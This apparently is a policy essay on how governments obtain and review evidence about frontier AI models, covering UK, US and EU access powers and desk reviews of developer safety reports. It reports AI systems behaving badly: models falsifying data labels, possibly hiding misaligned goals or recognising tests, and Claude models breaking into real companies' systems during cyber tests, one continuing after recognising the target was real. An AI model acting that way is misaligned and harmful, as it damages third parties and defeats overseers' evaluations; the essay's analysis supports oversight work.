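The AI Security Institute (AISI) published a policy statement, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), on the day of Narayan's speech. AISI argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices companies use to manage its risks, and that risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. It wants to work with developers on better practices, which could later inform formal technical standards, but it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

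AISI could not have mandated anything, and it had just spent weeks without assured access to American models, so a conciliatory tone made practical sense. But the statement creates a problem for anyone who wants to rely on developers' results. If the main risks now arise during development, the evidence about them consists of training records, internal test results and logs of how staff use unreleased models. Only the developer holds these, and AISI has not asked for a right to see them.

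On 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed a statutory body that could test AI systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) object in *AI & Human Rights*, a commentary from the law firm Brabners, that an Act would take time to draft and that a single body for every sector might lack specialist knowledge. The second objection is weaker for frontier models, because AISI already has specialists in them.

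Byrne's committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published its own report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. The report lists ten gaps in British law, and treats the lack of a legal power to access models and the lack of independent verification of safety claims as separate gaps. This separation is right because an institute can have a model for a week and still be unable to check how the developer reached its conclusion. The committee also points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that anyone will act when public and company assessments of a model differ.

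A House of Commons select committee heard that AI companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. It called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament and a new regulator, separate from AISI. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator could require independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, and delay or prohibit a release. AISI would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide which risks society should accept.

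In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, written on 29 November and published the next day, AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), said they were highly uncertain but believed that, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a further warning that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". The directors found no reliable evidence that those techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

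Part of the letter depends on evidence that AISI can get only from the companies. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports the passage Burnham read to MPs, in which the directors wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that this trend is accelerating. Outsiders can measure how well a released model writes code but cannot easily measure how much of a company's research it does. A company could stop reporting that figure at any time.

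Burnham responded on 30 November with four principles, which he called guardrails. One is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. Another is that developers are open about what they know and quick to report incidents. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says he wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI under Britain's presidency in 2027. The announcement asks companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with independent evaluation. It also mentions another £500 million for several purposes, including testing frontier AI. It does not propose requiring developers to give the experts access.

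AISI is also due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. As of 30 November it had not done so, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Standards could help even without legal force, because AISI could measure a developer's evidence against them. However, a company would not have to hand over that evidence unless a law or contract referred to the standards.

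Ministers have not ruled out legislation. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan in September whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In the same letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked how confident he was in the developers' own pre-release evaluations. Narayan has told Reuters that the government would consider binding rules if the voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public, but he has not said what would count as failure.

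### American agreements and state reporting laws

In August 2024 the American centre signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that provided for access to major new models before and after release. It has since renegotiated both, and in May 2026 it signed others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its agreements with these five large developers are another sign that companies will accept government testing without a statute, but a developer that withdrew would face no fine.

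A request from the American government nevertheless carries more weight than one from AISI. The June export restrictions showed that Washington can cut off a developer's foreign customers at short notice, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill has good reason to cooperate with its testers. But no rule specifies which records a developer must hand over or how complete they must be, and the government can use the same leverage to keep evidence from an ally. A federal statute could set such rules, but the FRONTIER Act was still a bill in autumn 2026, so developers had no duties under it.

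For now, the legal duties come from the states. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose, these large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This is one of the few legal duties anywhere that clearly covers models the public cannot use.

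Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. An institute can therefore trust the factual claims in a Californian developer's system card slightly more than it could before 2026, because a deliberate falsehood could now lead to a penalty. Because of the good-faith exception, the law offers no such protection against honest mistakes, such as the answers cut off at a length limit in the invented biology test.

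New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than SB 53's, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Like SB 53, it gives officials no right to test a model themselves. Under both laws, companies write the reports and send them to agencies whose main work is not evaluating AI. An institute would still need the transcripts and grades behind a summary to do more than a desk review.

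### What the EU's AI Act allows

The EU's AI Act requires developers to produce much of the evidence before anyone asks for it. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model (the "provider" in the Act) must keep technical documentation covering its training, testing and evaluation results. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Their developers must evaluate them, carry out and document adversarial tests, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, but developers of models already on the market at that point have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026.

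Article 91 lets the Commission request this documentation and any other information it needs to assess whether the provider is complying with the Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline, and mention the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. The Commission can also make a request on behalf of the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, if the panel shows it needs the information for its work.

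In the invented biology test, the Commission could use this power to request all 200 transcripts and the individual grades, and its staff would find the 30 truncated answers. If the company left those 30 out, it would risk a fine for the incomplete reply alone. AISI could ask for the same files but could do nothing if the company sent only the score. But the Commission has to know what to ask for. A request for transcripts of the final test would not cover an earlier, more alarming test that nobody outside the company had heard of.

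Under **Article 92**, the AI Office may evaluate a model to assess compliance when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at Union level, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. It must first consult the European AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission may request access to the model through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. Under the Act, officials in compliance cases therefore rely first on the developer's evidence and test the model only if that evidence is insufficient.

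Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to answer a request, gives a misleading answer or refuses access to its model. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The Commission must first give the provider a hearing and consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can also order changes to a model under Article 93.

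The Commission sent its first binding requests for information in late August 2026, within four weeks of its powers taking effect. A company must answer a request, but receiving one does not mean that it has broken the law. The Commission's speed is some evidence that it intends to use its powers. It is too early to tell whether the answers are better than what companies would have volunteered.

The Act's reach is least certain for unreleased models. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the 10^25 threshold, or after it becomes clear that it will. The Commission should learn of a powerful model while it is still in training, whereas AISI depends on the company to mention it. But the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company could argue that this exclusion protects a model in training, or one that only its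 staff use, from an evaluation under Article 92. Signatories of the EU's code of practice promise the AI Office a report on each model, which partly closes this gap.

The Act also does not require companies to get the AI Office's approval before releasing a model. If a company contests a request or answers it on the last permitted day, it may already have released the model by the time officials read the reply.

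### Speed and candour, or a right that lasts

The case for voluntary access rests partly on speed. AISI had findings on Astra ready by release day without a formal demand. An official who had to justify each request in law would have struggled to do the same work in a few days. AISI could also follow up surprises, such as the malicious code that Astra wrote for an unrelated project, without having to show that its questions concerned compliance with a statute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-release evaluations with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

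Supporters also argue that companies are more candid with a research partner than with a regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warns that regulatory powers would threaten AISI's status as a trusted, independent technical body. The argument is plausible, since a developer's engineers might hesitate to describe a weakness to someone who could fine their employer for it. It is also hard to test, because outsiders see only what developers chose to share and cannot tell whether AISI has received more candid answers than the AI Office will.

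The opposite worry is that an institute that needs a company's goodwill will go easy on it. AISI's post on Astra is some evidence against this, because it opened with a comparison unfavourable to OpenAI. AISI may have held back other unfavourable findings, but the post shows that an institute can depend on a developer and still publish results the developer won't like.

Supporters of compulsion can point to September 2026, when AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 despite its good record and long-standing agreements. Many completed tests do not answer this point, because the missing models may not be a random sample. A developer has the most reason to withhold a model when it expects an embarrassing result, and a government has the most reason to intervene when a model is unusually good at hacking. Suppose an institute tests 30 models, finds serious problems in three (10%), and does not get two others.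 If it applied the same rate to those two, it would expect to have missed 0.2 models with serious problems. If companies had withheld them because of serious problems, it would have missed two.

But the September dispute is weaker evidence for a British law than it seems. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee itself notes that most of the leading developers are based in the United States or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make disclosure a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic had offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the condition would not have applied. The EU has a similar difficulty, because the AI Act's duties generally begin when a company places a model on the EU market. A legal power still applies if a company changes its mind, but it gives much less protection if the company's home government tells it to keep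 the model in the country.

A legal power to demand evidence is more useful when a company already sells the model and wants to keep its evidence private. Under a voluntary agreement, a developer can give an institute three days with the model and decline to provide the transcripts of its own tests. Under Article 91, it would have to produce them or risk a fine, and it could not lawfully leave out those with unfavourable results. The strongest reason for a legal power is therefore access to internal results on released models, although the British debate has mostly been about access to models before release.

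The two sides disagree less than they seem to about who should hold such a power. The Tony Blair Institute opposes making AISI a regulator but supports a narrow law on frontier AI that leaves details such as model access to later, more flexible rules. Byrne's committee also wants enforcement powers and would give them to a body separate from AISI. AISI could then go on testing by agreement, and a company that refused would have to deal with the regulator. Developers might still not be fully candid, since they would expect AISI's findings to reach the regulator, but AISI's own staff would not penalise them. Some developers may not object to legislation. In a November essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for legislation that included testing, auditing and independent evaluators.

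Cavanaugh and Camilleri see the dispute as a reason for AISI to depend less on early access. They want AISI to support British assurance firms, help set the requirements those firms must meet, and let the national accreditation service certify them. Having more firms would not by itself produce more evidence, because certified firms must also get the model and test results from the developer, and they have no more power than AISI to demand them.

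## Reviewing a developer's safety report instead of retesting the model

An institute that cannot get access to a model, or can test it for only a few days, can still review the developer's report. Institutes with plenty of testing time also need to review these reports, because testing cannot show how the company trained the model or how its staff use it.

### What the reviewer receives

The most common safety report is the system card, which covers a single model. In a risk report, a company argues how dangerous its models are as of a certain date, including when the company uses them itself. Some developers also write safety cases. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists three typical arguments for these. The developer can argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability (inability), that safeguards would prevent harm even if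 the model had the ability (control), or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful (alignment).

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, is structured much like a safety case. Its section on misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report also lists limitations, such as that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. This structure lets a government reviewer accept some claims, reject others, and spend limited testing time on the weakest.

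A long list of claims can provide less assurance than it appears to. Suppose a developer offers three arguments, any one of which would be enough, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, there is a 0.1% chance that all three are wrong. But if there is a 5% chance that the model recognises tests and behaves well only during them, and this would undermine all three arguments, the chance that they all fail is at least 5%. A reviewer therefore has to check which claims depend on the same assumption.

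### The EU's model report

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models specifies in unusual detail what a safety report should contain. The code is voluntary, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

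Signatories of that chapter send the AI Office a model report on each model with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* reproduces the chapter.

| Subject | What the developer provides |
|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | The principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, the topics it should refuse, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives) |
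| Reasons for proceeding | A detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including safety margins; the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail; and how the company made its decision |
| Tests | All results relevant to the risks; how the company ran and scored each test and elicited the model's performance; comparisons with human scores where they apply; and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation |
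| Testers | The access and resources that internal teams and outside evaluators had |
| Safeguards | All safety and security measures, and the limitations of the safety measures |
| Outside reports | Any available reports from independent evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and the reasons for choosing those evaluators |
| Further development | Broad plans for the next six months, and technical changes that affect the risks, such as reasoning that people find harder to read |

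GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* points out that the requirement to describe intended behaviour formalises an existing practice at OpenAI and Anthropic. The most useful item for a reviewer is probably the list of conditions under which the justification would fail, because it commits the developer in advance to what would count against its conclusion.

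According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories must also use qualified independent evaluators unless they cannot find any after reasonable efforts or their model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe. A developer that relies on either exception must justify it in the model report.

The AI Office should have the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions except where national security law requires them. But a developer the Office considers to be acting in good faith may send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report need not include test results, so the Office may have none to review for the first three weeks after release.

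Five samples can also easily miss a problem. In the invented biology test, the harness had cut off 30 of the 200 answers. Five random samples would include at least one of those 56% of the time, and 20 samples would do so 97% of the time. Five samples are almost useless for detecting rare behaviour. Apollo saw Astra falsify data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and five random samples would include one of those runs less than 1% of the time. Under the code, the AI Office can ask for a sufficiently large number of further samples, and it has legal powers to request more than the code provides.

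### The steps of a desk review

A reviewer can work through any of these documents in the same order:

1. Identify the claim. Write down what the developer asserts, about which version of the model and with which safeguards. If one sentence contains two findings, separate them.
2. Find the threshold that the claim refers to, in the version of the policy that applied on the day of the decision.
3. Trace the inference from test score to threshold. Write out every link and mark whether it is a measurement, a comparison or a judgment.
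4. Check what the developer left untested. Compare the tests with the way a capable attacker would work, who might have better tools, expert help and many attempts.
5. Look for evidence that would have changed the conclusion. Ask which result would have led to the opposite determination, and whether any of the tests could have produced it.
6. List the statements that rest on the developer's word.

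The threshold is often vague. Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments as of 2025, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy. But when a policy is this vague, a reviewer can check the developer's test scores and still have no definite threshold to compare them with.

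### Claude Opus 5.5: CB-1 but not CB-2

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. CB-1 capabilities relate to making known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 capabilities relate to making novel ones.

The first of these two findings is easy to accept. Anthropic says it "treats" the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which a cautious company might say whether or not it had proved them. The finding also burdens Anthropic, which released the model with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. The second finding, that the model lacks CB-2 capabilities, deserves most of the reviewer's time.

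Anthropic had recently updated its CB-2 threshold, which covers the development of novel biological and chemical weapons, according to its August risk report. A reviewer should compare the old and new wording and ask whether Opus 5.5 would have crossed the earlier threshold. The change may have been an improvement, but a reader who knows only the label "CB-2" could wrongly assume that its meaning had not changed.

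According to the card's summary, Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 does not have CB-2 capabilities because it differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's evaluations and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reasoned that these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human experts.

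An outsider can follow the comparison between the models and could check it with both sets of scores. But the comparison is only as reliable as the earlier finding, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published three weeks before, reported with some uncertainty. A modest difference between the models would be reassuring if the earlier model was far below the threshold, but might be enough to put the new model over it if the earlier one was close.

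The next step in the argument is that Opus 5.5 failed to improve on "several" of the weaknesses, which means it may have improved on others. A reviewer should ask Anthropic which weaknesses remain and whether those alone would still rule out CB-2. The rest of the argument depends on judgment, because no score establishes that a particular weakness is disqualifying or how much expertise a model has to replace, and two competent biologists could disagree about the same results.

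Anthropic has reasoned by comparison before. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, argued that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, thought the method made sense for thresholds that the earlier model had not passed, as long as a lower price and higher speed did not change the answer. He also complained that Opus 5 had reached the top of the scale on the autonomy tests, so Anthropic was relying on "vibes".

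Reviewers can fairly ask about price for Opus 5.5 too, because it costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical work, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). A budget that paid for 30 attempts at a task with Opus 5 would pay for about 50 with Opus 5.5. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would rise from 45% to 64% without any increase in the model's capability.

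Small differences can also add up over a series of models. If the first model scores 55 and each successor scores four points more than the one before, the developer can correctly call each difference modest, but the fourth successor will score 71 and cross a threshold of 70. A developer can guard against this by comparing every new model with the threshold as well as with its predecessor.

The most important untested possibility is that a user could make up for the model's weaknesses. According to thezvi, Anthropic said it treated Opus 5 as weaker in biology because the model wasted effort checking its own work and misjudged how large a task should be. An expert might correct such faults with a few instructions. The conclusion would change if an expert assisted by the model completed a task that neither could complete alone, so a reviewer should look for a test that could have produced that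 result.

Readers have to take Anthropic's word for other statements in the card, including that it tested both models under the same conditions and that the safeguards on Opus 5.5 match those on Fable. Anthropic also reports that, by its internal measures, AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its development, but nobody outside the company could measure this. It says external testing was consistent with its finding on AI research, but this does not support its finding on weapons.

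### GPT-6 Astra: Critical in cybersecurity

By designating GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI claims that the model has capabilities that meet its threshold for that level. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains its thresholds, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real critical systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. A reviewer would have to confirm that the same wording applied in September 2026.

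A record of Astra breaking into well-defended systems unaided would show most of what the threshold requires, and a specialist could check each step. Someone would still have to judge what counts as "many" and "well-defended". Most hacking tests use simulated networks or prepared problems, so someone also has to decide how well success there represents success against a real hospital or power company.

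How much this gap matters depends on how the institute will use the finding. If it only needs to decide whether OpenAI should apply its strictest safeguards, it can accept the designation, because a mistaken designation would make the company too careful. But it needs to know which systems the model broke into, and how, if it wants to warn a minister that criminals with this model could shut down hospitals.

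The designation rules out an inability argument for Astra in cybersecurity, so any case for releasing the model has to rest on control or alignment. OpenAI released it in September, so the reviewer should next take the claim that the safeguards are good enough through the same six steps. This second claim favours the company and is again a claim of absence, namely that no attacker will get past the filters in a way that matters. AISI's published tests of Astra cannot settle it because they mainly concerned the model's own behaviour and how well people could monitor it.

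### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The non-profit evaluator METR has published some of the most detailed desk reviews of developers' reports. These reviews mainly covered sabotage risk, the danger that a misaligned model, acting on its own, contributes to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that this risk from the company's models was very low but not fully negligible.

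In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was low but disagreed with parts of the argument. METR had the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, sample data from earlier tests, and answers to its questions. It graded each claim in the report on the information provided, the reasoning, and whether METR agreed. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 was unlikely to be able to pursue hidden aims on complex tasks without revealing them in its written reasoning. METR thought the model might have learned in training to act on such aims without writing them down, and might recognise a test without reasoning about it. METR also found that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some forms of sabotage, such as poisoning training data.

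The review also improved the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic fixed or answered many of them before the final version, which listed three significant issues and nine minor ones.

METR objected more strongly the next time. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, again agreed that the risk was very low but raised two major disagreements. METR thought the alignment tests might be unreliable because the model could recognise them, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It also found little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Anthropic's evidence for such a limit came mainly from a small survey of its own staff. METR recorded its position as "uncertain" on the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned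 goals from Anthropic's tests.

METR learned some of the most useful facts only through private correspondence. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably did less well than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had faults nobody had caught. Anthropic also disclosed that its automated scan for training tasks that rewarded seeking power had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Staff had checked those tasks by hand, which reduced METR's concern.

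In May 2026, METR reviewed another Anthropic report's argument that models no more capable than Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR (2026) accepted the conclusion but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey, and had counted one missing response as a negative. The size of such a survey can matter more than one miscounted answer. If ten randomly chosen employees all answer "no", up to about 26% of staff could still think "yes", at 95% confidence. METR also criticised the questions and pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI greatly speeds up research before it fully automates it.

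METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR also said it would have been less confident in the conclusion of Opus 4.6's sabotage report if the model had not already been public for weeks without a major incident. An institute that reviews a report before the model's release has no record of public use to consider. Using the same documents as METR, it could reasonably have refused to accept either conclusion.

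METR also published separate reviews of the original sabotage report for Opus 4.6 and of a revised text it received on 3 March (METR, 2026). This practice is worth copying because readers who see only the corrected report cannot tell how good the developer's first attempt was.

### Written assurances from developers

Some facts about a model are hard for an outsider to establish even with access to the model, so METR asks developers to confirm them in writing. It introduced an "assurance checklist" for its 2025 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model's abilities and the results of monitoring the model's reasoning were not misleading. Sato, commenting for METR on the forum LessWrong, said that the published report left out details and specific wording of the checklist, but that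 the omissions did not affect the report's conclusions.

METR disclosed more about OpenAI's answers in its report on a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where it set its key assumptions beside summaries of what OpenAI had asserted. One assumption was that OpenAI had not trained the model in a way that would encourage it to hide relevant information. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied updated answers to an earlier risk questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve the post in which METR (2026) described the evaluation.

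The checklist METR gave Anthropic in 2025 is public, though the answers are not. METR asked the company to confirm, among other things, that:

- it had not trained the model to conceal abilities relevant to its thresholds
- it had not penalised the model for writing down thoughts about deception
- it had never seen the model deliberately do badly on a test
- METR's access was good enough to draw out performance close to the best that Anthropic had seen internally

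The answer about penalised reasoning shows both the value and the weakness of written assurances. If a company penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, which makes its reasoning poor evidence of what it intends. Anthropic at first indicated that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. An institute that accepted the first answer without asking for details would have relied on a mistaken assurance, even if the person who wrote it was honest.

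METR also tried to check the answers by asking Anthropic to let employees read them, so that anyone who knew of an error could object. It obtained permission to interview staff who had not seen the answers, but had interviewed only one by the time of publication. That person's account contained no substantial inconsistencies, but this is weak evidence because different teams at the company know different things. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing, in effect, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

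A government institute could use the same method with more legal power behind it. The AI Office can threaten to fine a developer for a misleading answer, whereas METR had only its agreement with the company. In either case, it helps if the developer's statements are precise enough to disprove. A single record could refute "no training run penalised the model for the content of its reasoning", while "training pressure was negligible" is hard to prove false.

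### What a report can leave out

One argument for desk review is that it needs no computing time, secure connection to the model or version with its safeguards removed. But a thorough review takes a long time. METR began its formal review of the pilot report on 20 August 2025 and published on 28 October, almost ten weeks later. That is longer than AISI planned for even its slowest tier of testing. Reviewers can find gaps in an argument within a few days, but following up on them takes much longer.

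A better argument for reviewing the report is that a review can cover more than the model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, because harm can come from a company's security and decision-making as well as from the model, and can occur even if the company never releases the model. METR asked whether Anthropic had penalised the model's reasoning, how it monitored its own use of the model, and whether any employee had raised concerns. A test of the model would not have answered these questions. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when they no longer apply. This suits a review of internal controls, which a company can change quickly.

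The main objection is that a report leaves out whatever the developer failed to test. METR's reviews suggest that an expert can often find gaps in the developer's argument and notice missing tests, but cannot tell what those tests would have shown. METR noticed that Anthropic had discussed misalignment arising from one stage of training and neglected others. It also noticed that Anthropic's case relied on an unlisted assumption, that no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale. METR drew on its knowledge of the field to make both points.

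The reviewer is in a weaker position when the developer left out a test it ran, or ran one badly without noticing. METR learned of the faulty side-task experiments because Anthropic told it. An institute may be able to find such faults itself by reading transcripts, but that requires going beyond the report. If a claim of absence depends on an untested assumption, the reviewer can test the assumption, ask the developer to test it, or decline to accept the claim.

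An institute can reduce its dependence on the developer's choice of tests by listing the tests it expects before it opens the report. Reviewers who read the developer's list first may start to treat it as complete. For the CB-2 finding, a team might list a trial with expert biologists, tests on a version of the model that does not refuse, and tests after further training on the relevant tasks. If the report covers only the version that does not refuse, the team knows to ask about the trial and the further training. This method will still miss any danger that neither the institute nor the developer has thought of.

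## Whether the developer's own evaluators are competent and objective

A reviewer who finds no gap in a developer's report still has to judge whether the evaluators would have noticed a mistake in their tests and whether they would have reported it. Auditors call these criteria competence and objectivity. An institute can request particular records to assess both, but developers publish few of them.

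### Signs of a competent team

An institute can start by asking who wrote the questions, who graded the answers, and what relevant work they have done. A virologist may never have tried to make a language model perform at its best, and an engineer may not recognise a dangerous answer about viruses, so a team needs both. According to Business Standard, an Anthropic paper of 13 November 2026 similarly recommended that psychologists, biologists and political scientists work on safety tests alongside technical staff.

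A team's past predictions are better evidence than its qualifications. Before an institute begins its own test, it can ask the developer's team to write down the result it expects, with a range that should contain the true figure 80% of the time. Over 20 such predictions, about 16 of the institute's results should fall inside the ranges. If only 10 do, the team is almost certainly overconfident, because a team with accurate ranges would do that badly less than 1% of the time. If the model turned out more capable than predicted in nine of the ten misses, the team either does too little to draw out the model's capabilities or favours low estimates. This method assumes that the institute's results are right, so a long run of misses is a reason to examine both sides' work.

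Elicitation is easier to judge from a series of scores than from one. If the model in the invented biology test gets 41% with one attempt per question, 50% with five and 57% with 25, its score is still rising at 25 attempts, so 57% is only a lower bound on what it can do. If the scores were 41%, 44% and 44%, more attempts would probably add little, although a better tool might still raise the score.

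A competent team also checks its equipment. Before a hacking test, staff can try to reach an outside website from the machine the model will use, and can solve each task themselves in the intended way. These checks take little effort compared with the test itself.

### The breaches during Anthropic's cyber tests

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during safety tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the security company Irregular supplied the test environments. Each test was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left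 the machines online.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it identified the target as real.

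The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until late July, when OpenAI's disclosure that its models had attacked Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and had found all three incidents by the next day. It reviewed 141,006 runs. Reading them at five minutes each would have taken almost 12,000 hours, so the search must have been largely automatic and could have missed something.

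Anthropic admits that it and Irregular could have checked every route to the internet before the tests, watched the logs during them, and read the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards. Meta and Google had similar cases in 2026 that also involved Irregular. AISI's own cyber tests went wrong in the same month as Anthropic's disclosure, so government evaluators make this kind of mistake too. No published evidence suggests that Irregular's measurements of Astra's hacking ability are wrong, but an institute that relies on them should ask how Irregular checked the test environment.

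The breaches are weak evidence about the accuracy of Anthropic's published scores. Only six runs led to a breach, about one in 23,500, so removing them would hardly change an average. Claude used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, so the incidents do not show advanced hacking skills that the tests had missed. But Anthropic was looking for harm to outsiders, and a run can produce a wrong score without harming anyone. For example, a model with unintended internet access might raise its score by looking up the solution to a challenge.

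A faulty environment can also lower scores. In two of the three incidents, Claude turned to the internet after having trouble reaching its intended target. If a second fault had put the target out of reach, no model could have solved the challenge as intended. Anthropic's first cyber benchmark, Cybench, had 40 challenges, and one unsolvable challenge in a set that size lowers the highest possible score by 2.5 percentage points. Anthropic's post includes neither the scores for the affected challenges nor the reason the targets were hard to reach. An institute would need both before using those results.

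The incidents show that a developer can state a test condition in good faith and be wrong about it for months. A system card saying these tests ran without internet access would have been false, and nobody involved would have known. An institute should therefore ask for the network log, because the team's statement is evidence only of what the team believed.

Anthropic's conduct is mostly reassuring about its objectivity. It published embarrassing facts within a week of finding them, and the two organisations it had reached had not noticed the break-ins. Its interpretation calls for more caution, because Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, and that reading reflects better on the product it sells. The misleading prompt supports that reading, but Opus 4.7's behaviour fits it less well, because the model recognised in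 all four runs that the system was real and continued anyway. An institute can accept Anthropic's account of what happened and wait for an independent judgment of why it happened. At the time of the post, Anthropic was discussing a review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts.

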